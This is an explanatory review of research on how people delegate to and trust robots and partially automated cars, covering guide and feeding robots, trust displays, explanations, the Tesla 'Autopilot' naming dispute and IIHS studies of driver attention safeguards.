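By 2025, companies were promising to put remotely operated robots into homes within a year. They have reason to be cautious, because the remotely operated robot in the survey scored no better on agency than the fully autonomous one. Over a third of participants raised security or trust concerns about the operators, even for tasks involving plants and mail. They did not want a stranger to see their parcels or their address.

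Trust would help, since in the regression a participant who trusts the operator gives the remotely operated robot 2.6, about the same as the user-programmed robot. Yang and colleagues doubt that people would fully trust a third party with every chore. But some participants preferred an operator for looking after a pet or a parent because they wanted a human involved, and one compared it to hiring a pet sitter.

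The survey described an intrusive version of the service, in which the professional could log in whenever the robot was on. People might rate a robot that asked before each login more highly, though nobody tested this. A harder case is a robot that normally works alone but calls a remote operator when it gets stuck. Its owner might not know whether software or a person is handling her laundry, a form of mode confusion. The company could show when an operator is connected, and let the owner try to free the robot or demonstrate what to do before it calls one.

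### What blind travellers kept for themselves

A robot guide for blind people has to deal with strangers as well as its user. In *Beyond Omakase*, Kamikubo, Kayukawa and colleagues (2025) studied a suitcase-shaped robot that leads its user by the handle. It plans a route and steers around people, but tends to stop in a crowd because its software prioritizes safety. *Omakase* is Japanese for leaving a decision to someone else.

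Thirteen blind people walked four routes with the robot through a busy museum in Japan. They could switch freely between three modes. In omakase mode they followed the robot. In monitor mode they asked what was going on, and in boss mode they took charge, for example by calling "Excuse me" or telling the robot to wait. An experimenter walking a step behind supplied the robot's answers and announcements.

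Participants' choices depended on what people nearby were doing. When people stood still in the way, participants usually asked what was there and then took control. When people were walking past, participants asked and then went back to following in 79 per cent of cases, because the path soon cleared. In queues, most of their commands told the robot to follow the person in front. So participants left most of the steering to the robot but negotiated with strangers themselves.

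In interviews, ten of the thirteen participants said they would rather ask bystanders questions themselves than leave it to the robot. One doubted that the robot could tell whether a line of people was the right queue. Another thought a warning from the robot would seem too assertive. But some wanted the robot to play a sound or announce itself, because they found calling out embarrassing. All thirteen wanted to be able to question and command the robot, and nine also wanted the option of just following it.

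The set-up exaggerates how keen people were to take charge. On every route, two actors blocked the way completely, so participants had little choice but to get them to move. Some participants also made mistakes when they took charge, telling people to step aside without realising that these people were in the queue they were supposed to join.

### Three weeks with the same kind of robot

In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) had six people, five blind and one with low vision, use a similar suitcase robot at the museum once a week for three weeks. This time the robot worked without a hidden helper. One button made it say "Excuse me, please move", a second made it ask for help, and a third gave an AI-generated description of the scene. The table shows the share of interactions with bystanders in which participants let the robot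 speak for them.

| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0% | 57% | 13% | Wanted to do what sighted people do, but the second week was noisy |
| P2 | 83% | 88% | 93% | People paid more attention to the robot |
| P3 | 86% | 100% | 100% | Its voice carried better |
| P4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Found it hard to call out to strangers |
| P5 | 20% | 100% | 100% | Grew used to the robot and trusted it more |
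| P6 | 0% | 20% | 55% | Asked people herself out of habit at first, then found the robot louder |

The average rose from 48 per cent in the first week to 77 per cent in the second and stayed there. Some of the percentages are based on very few events. P1's fall from 57 to 13 per cent was a change from four of seven interactions to one of eight, judging by the numbers of alerts and responses that Hata and colleagues report.

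Hata and colleagues contrast this with the earlier finding that people preferred to handle such encounters themselves. But the two teams classified the same act differently. When a participant told the robot to ask people to move, Kamikubo and colleagues recorded it as boss mode because the participant had given a command, while Hata and colleagues recorded it as delegation because the robot did the speaking. In Kamikubo and colleagues' study, when people stood in the way, participants spoke for themselves in 64 per cent of their commands and had the robot speak in about 27 per cent. By Hata and colleagues' definition, they delegated roughly three in ten of those requests.

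That is still well below the later figures, so labels explain only part of the difference. A button that triggers a loud voice is easier to use than an experimenter standing behind you, and the second group had more practice. They increasingly delegated the talking, but they still decided whether to ask at all, and often chose not to. P4 never spoke to anyone herself when the robot could do it, yet she responded to only a third of its obstacle alerts in the first week and just over half in the third week.

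Participants also learned to interpret the robot's movements. P2 learned that small movements back and forth meant it was searching for a way through, so she waited before intervening. Over the three weeks, participants agreed significantly more that the robot should be the one to ask people to move, or to ask for help. Their confidence that they knew what to do in difficult situations did not rise significantly, though six people are too few to rule out a real improvement. The robot could not always do what they had delegated to it. In the third week it repeatedly got stuck at a slanted wall, and participants had to explain the problem to someone who could move it by hand. Several said they would be uncomfortable asking strangers to do that.

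### Control without commands

Giving a robot commands can become a chore. Someone who eats with a robot's help may have to signal for every mouthful, even in the middle of a conversation. Gupta and colleagues propose "implicit control", where the robot acts by itself but adjusts to things the person does anyway. They think people can feel in control of such a robot without giving any commands.

The evidence for this comes from users' comments about two feeding robots. The first robot waits while the user is busy, which it detects through glasses fitted with a motion sensor and a microphone that picks up chewing and speech. Fifteen people without motor impairments and two with them compared it with a robot that waited for the user to open their mouth and one that ran on a timer. The second robot films the user's face and adjusts how fast and how close it approaches when it detects signs of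 discomfort. Twenty-six people, none with impairments, compared it with a version that never adapted.

Of the 15 relevant comments in each study, 11 in the first and 13 in the second described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond to the person. One user with an impairment said of the glasses, "I'm in control of the meal". Users found the glasses and the timer about equally undemanding, but felt more in control with the glasses. How much control people feel can therefore vary even when a robot leaves them very little to do.

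The evidence for the broader claim is thin. The counts include only people who mentioned control, so the 13 comments come from at most half of the second study's participants. The researchers asked those participants which version they would choose and why, but did not ask about control. One person coded the comments from each study, starting from themes the team expected to find, and some of the authors had helped to build the robots. Comments about the robot adapting to preferences also counted towards the sense of control, including a remark that it was "much faster".

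Some participants still preferred to command the robot by opening their mouth, because they knew exactly how to make it come or wait. Others felt they had to keep unnaturally still while wearing the glasses, or had to watch the robot because it sometimes missed that they were still chewing. One person in the second study felt able to stop the robot by reacting to it. That robot adjusted its speed and its final distance from the face, which gave the person some influence but did not guarantee that it would stop if they choked. Gupta and her co-authors suggest that designers can combine implicit control with an explicit safety override.

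### How much control is enough

The best evidence that a little control has a large effect on people's willingness to delegate comes from research on software rather than robots. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; published in *Management Science* in 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied people who avoid a forecasting formula after seeing it make mistakes, even if it beats human forecasters.

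In the first of their three experiments, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test. They could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using their own. A second group could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could overrule 10 of the 20 completely. A fourth group saw every forecast and could use it as they liked.

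People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could modify it, and they made better forecasts as a result. In the second experiment, the size of the permitted changes made little difference. In the third, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more inclined to believe that the model was better than they were. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily greater control.

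This small amount of control could affect participants' pay, which was up to five dollars depending on their average error. The model's usual error of 17.5 percentiles would earn them two dollars. Adjusting its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles could in principle have cut the error to 7.5, worth four dollars, or raised it to 27.5, worth nothing. But earlier research cited in the paper found that people often make an algorithm's forecasts worse when they adjust them. The benefit came mostly from getting people to rely on the model, and the limit on adjustments kept them from making its forecasts much worse.

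A robot designer could let users make small adjustments, as in the forecasting experiments, such as shifting a feeding robot's stopping point by a few centimetres or having a guide robot walk a little closer to the wall. Since people in those experiments hardly cared how much they could change, a dial that did nothing might please users just as well for a while. An experiment could test this by giving one group a working dial and another a dummy, then having the robot make a mistake that only the working dial could correct. Unlike a forecaster, who can take as long as she likes and at worst loses a few dollars, someone being fed by a robot has only a second or two to react as the fork approaches her mouth, so she needs to be able to stop it more than she needs to adjust it.

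## How displays, explanations, voices and names change reliance

In the forecasting experiments, people relied more on a statistical model when they could adjust its answers a little, even though the model was no better. Designers can also change reliance without giving users more control. A confidence meter, a spoken explanation, a friendly voice or a product name may affect how much people delegate to a robot, even when its abilities stay the same.

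Whether more reliance is an improvement depends on how much people already trust the machine. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Suppose an office robot crosses a lobby without trouble in 80 per cent of attempts. An operator who expects 95 per cent overtrusts it and may leave it to navigate a crowd it can't handle. One who expects 50 per cent undertrusts it and steers when she could be doing something else. A design that raises trust helps the second operator but harms the first.

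People also compare the robot with themselves. Williams et al. (2023) describe both trust and self-confidence as playing a substantial role in decisions to rely on automation, and *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) likewise treats the two together. In the simplest case, where a failure costs the same whoever causes it, the operator should hand over when

P(robot succeeds) > P(she succeeds).

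A person deciding whether to hand over control has to estimate both the robot's chance of success and her own, so two people who trust a robot equally can sensibly make different choices. Researchers can test people's estimates of the robot by asking them to bet money on either its success or a fair coin toss. Someone who bets on the robot presumably thinks it will succeed more than half the time.

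### A display of the robot's confidence

Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, studied operators who could change a robot's autonomy mode while it drove. The operators had to follow the correct path and avoid obstacles while doing secondary tasks. Their pay depended on time, collisions, wrong turns and the secondary tasks, which gave them good reason to use the automation and to take over when it failed. The researchers made the robot less reliable for part of some runs and varied when this happened.

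Early failures lowered trust during the run more than later ones did, but the usual questionnaire at the end didn't show this. Suppose an operator rates her trust in a robot from 0 to 10 during a ten-minute run. If the robot fails early, she might rate it 3 for five minutes and 8 for the next five, averaging 5.5. If it fails late, she might rate it 8 for nine minutes and 3 for the last one, averaging 7.5. If the questionnaire mostly reflects how she feels at the end, the first robot will score 8 and the second 3, even though she trusted the second more on average. Desai and his colleagues also found that trust has inertia, meaning it adjusts slowly when the robot changes.

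The researchers then added an indicator of the robot's confidence. Yanco, one of the co-authors, says in the talk *Designing Robots for Humans* that operators with the indicator reported no more or less trust than those without it, but chose better between the modes. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload. Yanco advises giving feedback only when the robot is failing.

Measuring only trust would have missed the indicator's effect. The operators' overall opinion of the robot may have stayed the same while the indicator helped them decide when to rely on it. Similarly, a fuel gauge may not change a driver's opinion of her car, but it helps her choose when to stop for petrol.

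However, the 12 people who drove without the indicator averaged 37 years old, while the 16 who drove with one averaged 22, and younger operators may switch modes more readily with or without an indicator. The groups are also too small to show that trust stayed exactly the same. The team's accounts differ on this point, since in the project report reproduced by Grantome, a database of research grants, the team credits status feedback with improving trust. The team also reports there that operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation. If so, a designer could raise trust by showing people less, which is a good reason not to treat trust as the goal.

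In an earlier experiment, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that drops in reliability changed both participants' trust and when they switched modes. But participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. An operator who has just hit a box may trust the robot less as a result.

Displays can also affect what people think a robot knows. Hudspeth, Balali and colleagues had people mark part of a room as off limits to a robot, using physical markers, a map or augmented reality (AR), which draws graphics over a view of the real room. Afterwards people got no feedback, watched the robot drive around the space, or saw the region as an AR fence or on a map. Both the interface and the feedback affected how much they trusted the robot to know and avoid the region. Watching the robot drive along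 the boundary is better evidence than seeing an AR fence, because it would reveal whether the robot had misjudged its position in the room. A fence drawn from the person's own input could look perfect despite that error.

A robot can express doubt without a screen. In *Expressing a robot's confidence with motion-based artificial subtle expressions* (2013), a robot that is unsure of its advice turns slowly to the person before giving it. This could help people in a corridor who have never seen the operator's display. But such doubt may not make people more careful. In experiments on everyday explanations, one of which used a seemingly autonomous robot, people accepted an explanation more often when the speaker sounded uncertain, perhaps because hesitation suggested careful thought.

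### Telling drivers how and why

An explanation can tell the driver what is wrong, while a confidence meter shows only that something may be. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested two kinds of message in a driving simulator. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course in a car that braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard how the car was about to act ("Car is braking"), one heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), one heard both, and one heard nothing.

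Drivers who heard only how the car would act ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both how and why. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only how the car would act made drivers passive, as if the car had also taken over the steering, or left them wondering why it was braking. Drivers who heard both parts drove most safely but reported the most negative feelings, while those who heard only why felt best. Koo and colleagues recommend giving both parts in critical situations, despite the annoyance, and only the reason when little is at stake.

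This is weaker evidence for explanations than it may appear. When drivers were not told how the car would act, telling them why ("Obstacle ahead") made no difference to how often they left the road. Messages that included a reason did lead people to rate the car more highly on adjectives such as "intelligent" and "helpful". The experiment compared six measures of driving, including collisions, and found a significant effect only for leaving the road. The test statistic for that effect gives a p-value of about 0.011, but a standard correction for six measures would require one below about 0.008. The published result for mood is also overstated, with a reported p-value below 0.001 when the test statistic gives about 0.02.

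DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing* reports University of Michigan research in which explanations increased trust only if passengers heard them before the car acted. If the road is blocked, for example, a car could announce a detour, ask the passenger about it first, or take it and explain later. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, says explanations after the fact don't seem to do much.

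An explanation can increase a driver's trust without improving her judgement. Suppose a car brakes ten times, nine times for real obstacles and once for a shadow. The message "Car is braking" is true every time, so it doesn't help her spot the mistake, but "Obstacle ahead" gives her something to check. If she looks up and sees an empty road, she can press the accelerator before the van behind gets too close. If the explanation is so convincing that she doesn't look, it only makes her calmer about accepting the mistake.

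Explanations therefore improve judgement when people can check the reason, have time to check it, and can act on what they find. A robotaxi passenger often meets none of these conditions. An explanation may still make her ride more pleasant, but it will mostly affect whether she accepts what the car does. Other researchers have found that people's trust in a more transparent robot held steady when it behaved unexpectedly, while trust in a less transparent one fell. Steady trust is appropriate if the robot had a good reason for what it did, but not if it made an error.

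Koo's experiment can't show whether explanations help drivers catch a car's mistakes, because the car braked only in response to real hazards. One second would also have given drivers little time, since a car travelling at 65 miles per hour, the highest speed limit on the course, covers 29 metres in a second.

### A car called Iris

A voice can also affect trust through the personality it suggests. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, had 100 people use a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a third had the same automated car with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. An experimenter explained the unnamed automated car's features and what was about to happen, while Iris's voice followed almost the same script.

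Everyone drove two courses of about six minutes each. On the second, another car pulled out and hit them. The crash was clearly the other driver's fault and almost impossible to avoid. The researchers measured heart rate, and 42 students rated how startled the participants looked in videos. The researchers treated a calm reaction as a sign of trust.

| | Ordinary car | Automated car | Automated car called Iris |
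|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike mental abilities (0 to 10) | 2.6 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| Reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calm in the crash | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

Apart from the first row, the figures are standardised scores, so zero is roughly the average for all participants. People with Iris were clearly calmer than people with the unnamed automated car, and they blamed the car and its makers less, but their reported trust was not significantly higher (p = 0.14). Waytz and colleagues found greater overall trust by combining the questionnaire with the reactions to the crash.

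Calmness is a debatable measure of trust. People in the unnamed automated car said they trusted it much more than people in the ordinary car trusted theirs, but they were no calmer when it crashed. Heart rate and visible startle were only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.28). A familiar voice might also have soothed people without making them think that Iris drove any better. The results also don't show whether people would leave more of the driving to Iris, because the script suggested when to use the automation and the published measures don't include how long people used it.

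The ratings of mental abilities are more directly relevant to calibration. They covered how smart the car was and how well it could feel its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Both automated cars had the same driving technology, and so the same ability to anticipate a hazard, but people rated Iris higher on the combined measure. A name and a voice had apparently raised their estimate of what the car could do. Perceived mental abilities also statistically explained the increase in trust, but this result is less impressive because asking how well a car anticipates events is close to asking whether one trusts it to drive.

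Waytz and colleagues, whose research General Motors partly funded, point out that an automated car is of little benefit if nobody will use it. That is a good argument for a friendly voice in a car that drives well by itself, but a weaker one for partial automation, where the driver must supervise all the time. If Iris makes the driver overestimate how well the car anticipates hazards, the driver may watch the road less closely. The participants hardly looked away from the road with either automated car, but six minutes is too short to show whether they would on a daily commute.

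### Following a robot that had already got lost

People can follow a robot in an emergency even after seeing it perform poorly. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), participants first followed a guide robot indoors in an ordinary situation, and for half of them it performed poorly. The researchers then set off fire alarms and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants went the way the robot pointed, despite a marked exit nearby, including those it had just guided poorly.

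If about 13 people in the experiment saw the robot perform badly and none refused to follow it, the true refusal rate in that situation could still be as high as roughly 20 per cent. The result is strong evidence against the idea that most people would stop following a robot after it performed badly, but it does not show that people will always follow one.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers found only one way to stop people from following the robot, which was to have it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

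The researchers offered several explanations other than trust. Participants may have realised that they were in no real danger. They may have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought the experiment required it. Many were university students, who may trust technology more than other people do. These doubts are serious because *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2019), by members of the same team, bases its account of trust on risk. If a participant thought the fire was fake, she took no risk by following the robot, so her doing so would be little evidence of whether she trusted it.

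Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments also disagree, with some supporting their framework and others conflicting with it. In a navigation task with two rounds, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found a significant loss of trust after a single robot failure. Wagner and colleagues also discuss how hard trust is to study. A simulation lets researchers repeat a situation exactly, but participants know they can't get hurt. Smoke and alarms in a real building are more convincing, but an ethics committee will not allow a real fire.

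Whether people follow a robot also depends on their alternatives. A visitor who has been in a building for only a few minutes doesn't know it well, so even a robot that got lost earlier may seem a better guide than her own memory. She might also think that finding a meeting room and finding a fire exit are separate skills, and so not judge the robot's ability to do the second by its failure at the first. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that people in emergencies tend to form calm, orderly crowds and follow them, and other evacuation research has found that people tend to follow a crowd instead of a robot's directions. This experiment had no crowd, so the participants may have followed the robot mainly because nothing else was moving towards an exit.

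A person in a hurry has to guess what a robot can do from its appearance and name. Robinette wondered whether people would leave their babies with a robot because it carried a sign saying "child-care robot".

### What "Autopilot" seems to permit

In *What's in a name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed drivers about the names of five partial automation systems. Drivers were more likely to think it safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called "Autopilot" than with any of the others. The survey is good evidence about first impressions, but it does not show how owners behave after they have read the manual and the car has reminded them a few times to hold the wheel.

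The names became a legal matter in California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in marketing from May 2021 onwards. It also objected to the claim that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive autonomously then and, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), still can't.

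The case went as follows:

- In November 2023, the DMV filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences.
- In November 2025, after a five-day hearing in July, an administrative law judge found the marketing misleading and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.
- On 16 December 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturer's licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot".
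- On 17 February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had complied and would avoid a suspension. Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla complied with the DMV's order, but in February 2026 it sued to reverse it and regain the right to use both names. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), the company argued that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing clear and repeated statements that they do not make the car autonomous. The DMV had argued that the marketing led to dangerous over-reliance.

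These positions can both be true of what drivers know, because someone can read and understand a warning and still base her everyday expectations on a name she sees and says far more often. But the case depended on whether the marketing was misleading, which a regulator can decide without measuring how drivers behave. To show that a name causes over-reliance, researchers would need to give drivers the same system under different names and compare how closely they watch the road.

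Tesla's change of name is a poor natural experiment on how names affect reliance, because the product and the price changed at about the same time. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), Tesla also discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. It then replaced the single payment of 8,000 dollars for Full Self-Driving with a subscription at 99 dollars a month. If drivers now pay more attention, it may be because different people are using a different system.

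Tesla customers have sued separately over similar claims. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order allowing customers in California to sue as a group. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* explains that there was no proof they had all seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware. The customers then asked the full court to review the decision. The ruling concerned whether they could sue together and does not affect the DMV's findings about the names.

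### Two displays for one uncertain robot

Suppose the employee at home sends the office robot across the lobby 100 times. The lobby is open on 80 trips, and the robot crosses without trouble on 95 per cent of them. The lobby is crowded on the other 20, and the robot succeeds on only 40 per cent. That makes 76 + 8 = 84 successful trips. If the employee steers, she succeeds 75 per cent of the time, whether the lobby is open or crowded.

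One display always reads "Automatic driving: 84% reliable". This accurate figure gives her a reason to leave every crossing to the robot, since 84 is more than 75. Another display stays blank when the lobby is open, but when the lobby is crowded it reads "Crowd ahead: 40% chance of getting through. Steer yourself?" This gives her a reason to delegate the 80 easy crossings and drive the 20 hard ones.

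| | Open lobby | Crowded lobby | Successful crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant figure | Robot drives, 76 of 80 | Robot drives, 8 of 20 | 84 |
| Warning when unsure | Robot drives, 76 of 80 | Employee drives, 15 of 20 | 91 |

The robot is the same in both rows, and she might well give it the same trust score, much as Desai's operators did. She gains seven successful crossings but is interrupted 20 times. The display would help even if it detected only half the crowds, since she would then succeed 76 + 4 + 7.5 = 87.5 times on average. However, a blank screen could then mean either that the lobby was open or that the robot had missed a crowd.

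The warning could also do harm. With a slow connection, the employee might get through a crowd only 30 per cent of the time. If she took over at every warning, she would succeed 76 + 6 = 82 times, two fewer than if she left everything to the robot. The warning would be accurate about the robot, but the question after it would lead her to take over when the robot was more likely to succeed. A better display for that connection would offer to wait until the crowd had thinned.

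## Keeping drivers attentive while the car steers

The employee at home had a display that warned her of crowds, so she could do other work until she had to step in. But a driver using partial automation has to keep watching the road. The car steers and keeps its distance, but it may drift out of its lane without warning, and the driver has to notice the mistake herself.

Keeping drivers attentive is harder when the car goes a long time without causing trouble. Suppose a commuter drives 40 miles a day, and the lane centring makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, or every 25 working days. If she is distracted 30 per cent of the time and the mistakes come at random, she will be watching the road for seven out of ten of them. On average, about 83 working days will pass before a mistake comes while she is distracted, so for about four months she could conclude from experience that checking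 her phone is safe.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave people the tasks that the designers can't think how to automate. The operator has to check that the system is working correctly, and take over or call someone more experienced if it isn't. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Taking over requires skill, which fades when the operator rarely uses it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises her first irony: the more advanced the control system, the more crucial the operator's contribution.

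Partial automation may not prevent enough crashes to justify its risk. Jessica Jermakian of IIHS, the insurers' research institute, says in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work—And Which Don't* that the institute's data show no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring. According to the same article, front crash prevention, which leaves the driving to the driver until a collision is close, halves front-to-rear collisions.

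### A month with the same car

*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an IIHS field trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, which combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

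IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a follow-up study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 29 people each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the three-year study, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups of nine or ten. In every group, people ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Those who had the car before Volvo changed the attention reminders became more distracted in the second half of the month. Those who had it after the change did not, but they were distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout.

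This does not show what effect the new reminders had, because by then the researchers had started recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways. The comparison with manual driving also has a weakness, because drivers choose when to switch Pilot Assist on and may do so because they want to eat a sandwich. That is less likely to explain the increase over the month.

### Force on the steering wheel

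Many cars use a torque sensor, which measures the turning force on the wheel, to check whether a driver is ready to steer. Someone who applies no force for a while has probably let go. But the sensor can fail to detect hands that rest on the wheel without turning it, and it can register force from a driver who is reading a message.

In a separate study by IIHS and MIT, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Autopilot relied entirely on a torque sensor to monitor them. If the sensor detected no force for a short time, Autopilot showed an icon, a flashing blue light and a message telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. Tapping the indicator stalk or moving a dial on the wheel also cleared the message.

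The participants drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was apparently not moving it enough, so the lesson these drivers could most easily learn was to nudge the wheel.

Between the first and fourth weeks, as drivers learned the system, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64 per cent. During the reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. The longer they had used the system, the sooner they let go again after a reminder. An engineer who looked only at the rate of escalations could easily conclude that the drivers had become more attentive.

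IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure. The longer a driver's attention wanders, the more likely a crash becomes, so several short lapses may be safer than one long one. But if the lapses become too frequent, the moments of attention between them are of little use. The reminders clearly led drivers to nudge the steering wheel more often, but not to watch the road more.

### Cameras on the driver's face

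A camera aimed at the driver's face can detect when she is looking at her lap. IIHS tested this ability for its first ratings of partial automation safeguards, which it announced in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Engineers covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, looked down and took their hands off the wheel. In cars that allow hands-free driving, they also held a foam block about the size of a phone, because a driver can be watching the road but have both hands too full to steer.

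None of the 14 systems passed every test, though Ford's two came closest. They alerted the driver immediately when something covered the camera lens or the driver's face, but didn't detect that the driver's hands were busy. BMW's system did not react to a covered lens or face, and the Mercedes-Benz had no driver-monitoring camera, but both cars detected when the driver's hands were off the wheel.

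Even an excellent camera only measures where the eyes point, and a driver planning dinner may face the road but take in little of it. Drivers who learn how long they can look away before the alert might also read a long message in short glances, much as the Tesla drivers learned when to nudge the wheel. A month-long field trial of camera-based systems could test whether drivers do this.

### Escalating warnings and lockouts

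IIHS wants a car to respond to an inattentive driver in stages:

1. Within 10 seconds, it gives two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message.
2. Before 20 seconds have passed, it adds a third kind or starts an emergency slowdown.
3. By 35 seconds at the latest, it starts to slow down. It also calls for help and prevents the driver from restarting the automation during that drive.

At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 290 metres in 10 seconds and about a kilometre in 35, so a car that meets these limits can still go a long way with nobody watching. Lexus's Teammate acted sooner than the limits require. When the test driver looked away while holding the foam block, it began alerting the driver after four seconds and slowing the car after 16. Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. One Lexus system and both Genesis systems took no emergency action when the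 driver ignored repeated warnings.

A slowdown protects a driver who has fainted or fallen asleep and cannot respond to a reminder. A lockout, which bars the driver from using the automation for a time, is meant to discourage misuse, but it affects only people who ignore warnings for long enough. In the Tesla study, only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of these led to a lockout for the rest of the trip. One driver received 12 of the 16 lockouts, so losing Autopilot until the next trip evidently did not deter that person much. Ten of the 14 drivers were never locked out, and a driver who answered every reminder in time could be distracted for most of a journey without a lockout.

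### Limits on where the system works

A carmaker can also restrict the system to suitable roads. General Motors (GM) uses satellite positioning to limit its Super Cruise system to highways its engineers believe the car can handle. IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*, an older article, called Super Cruise the only system with such a restriction at the time.

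Restricting automated steering to approved highways reduces the number of difficult situations, such as junctions and cyclists, without requiring anything of the driver. But it doesn't detect whether she is paying attention, and she could still come across a broken-down lorry. It could even make the drive less eventful and the rare failure more surprising. These are reasons to add driver monitoring, as GM does, while keeping the restriction.

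### What the ratings reward

The table shows six of the 14 systems, with the ratings most relevant to attention.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Cooperative steering | Safety features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good | Poor | Good |
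| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Good | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal | Good | Poor |

A system's overall rating doesn't always reflect how well it monitors drivers. BlueCruise did better at monitoring than Teammate, which had the best overall rating, but did badly in the category that covers seat belts, automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention. Super Cruise gives good reminders once it detects inattention, but the tests found gaps in that detection.

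As of January 2026, IIHS still listed only these 14 systems, in models from 2021 to 2024. Carmakers can change their software at any time, so a rating may not describe the car someone drives today. The Tesla ratings, for example, cover software from before the company's December 2023 recall. The tests also check only whether a car meets the institute's criteria; they don't measure how much each criterion reduces crashes.

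### Steering together with the car

Reminders are meant to bring back attention that has already drifted. Lane centring can instead give the driver a reason to keep steering. A cooperative design stays on while the driver moves the car within its lane, for example to leave more room for a lorry, whereas a noncooperative design switches off with any steering.

Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, describe the case for switching steering assistance off when the driver turns the wheel and the case for leaving it on. Switching it off may prevent mode confusion, since the driver doesn't have to wonder whether the car will correct her steering. Leaving it on lets her keep her hands on the wheel and feel what the car is doing. Earlier research they cite found that people steer sooner and make smaller corrections when their hands are already on the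 wheel. People who had been driving hands-free drifted farther from the centre of the lane when they intervened.

What she feels is force feedback, which comes from an electric motor that turns the wheel towards the angle the software wants. In a simplified model, the motor behaves like a spring. With θ for the actual angle of the wheel, θₛ for the software's preferred angle, *T* for the driver's turning force and *k* for the stiffness of the spring, the wheel settles at

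θ = θₛ + *T*/*k*.

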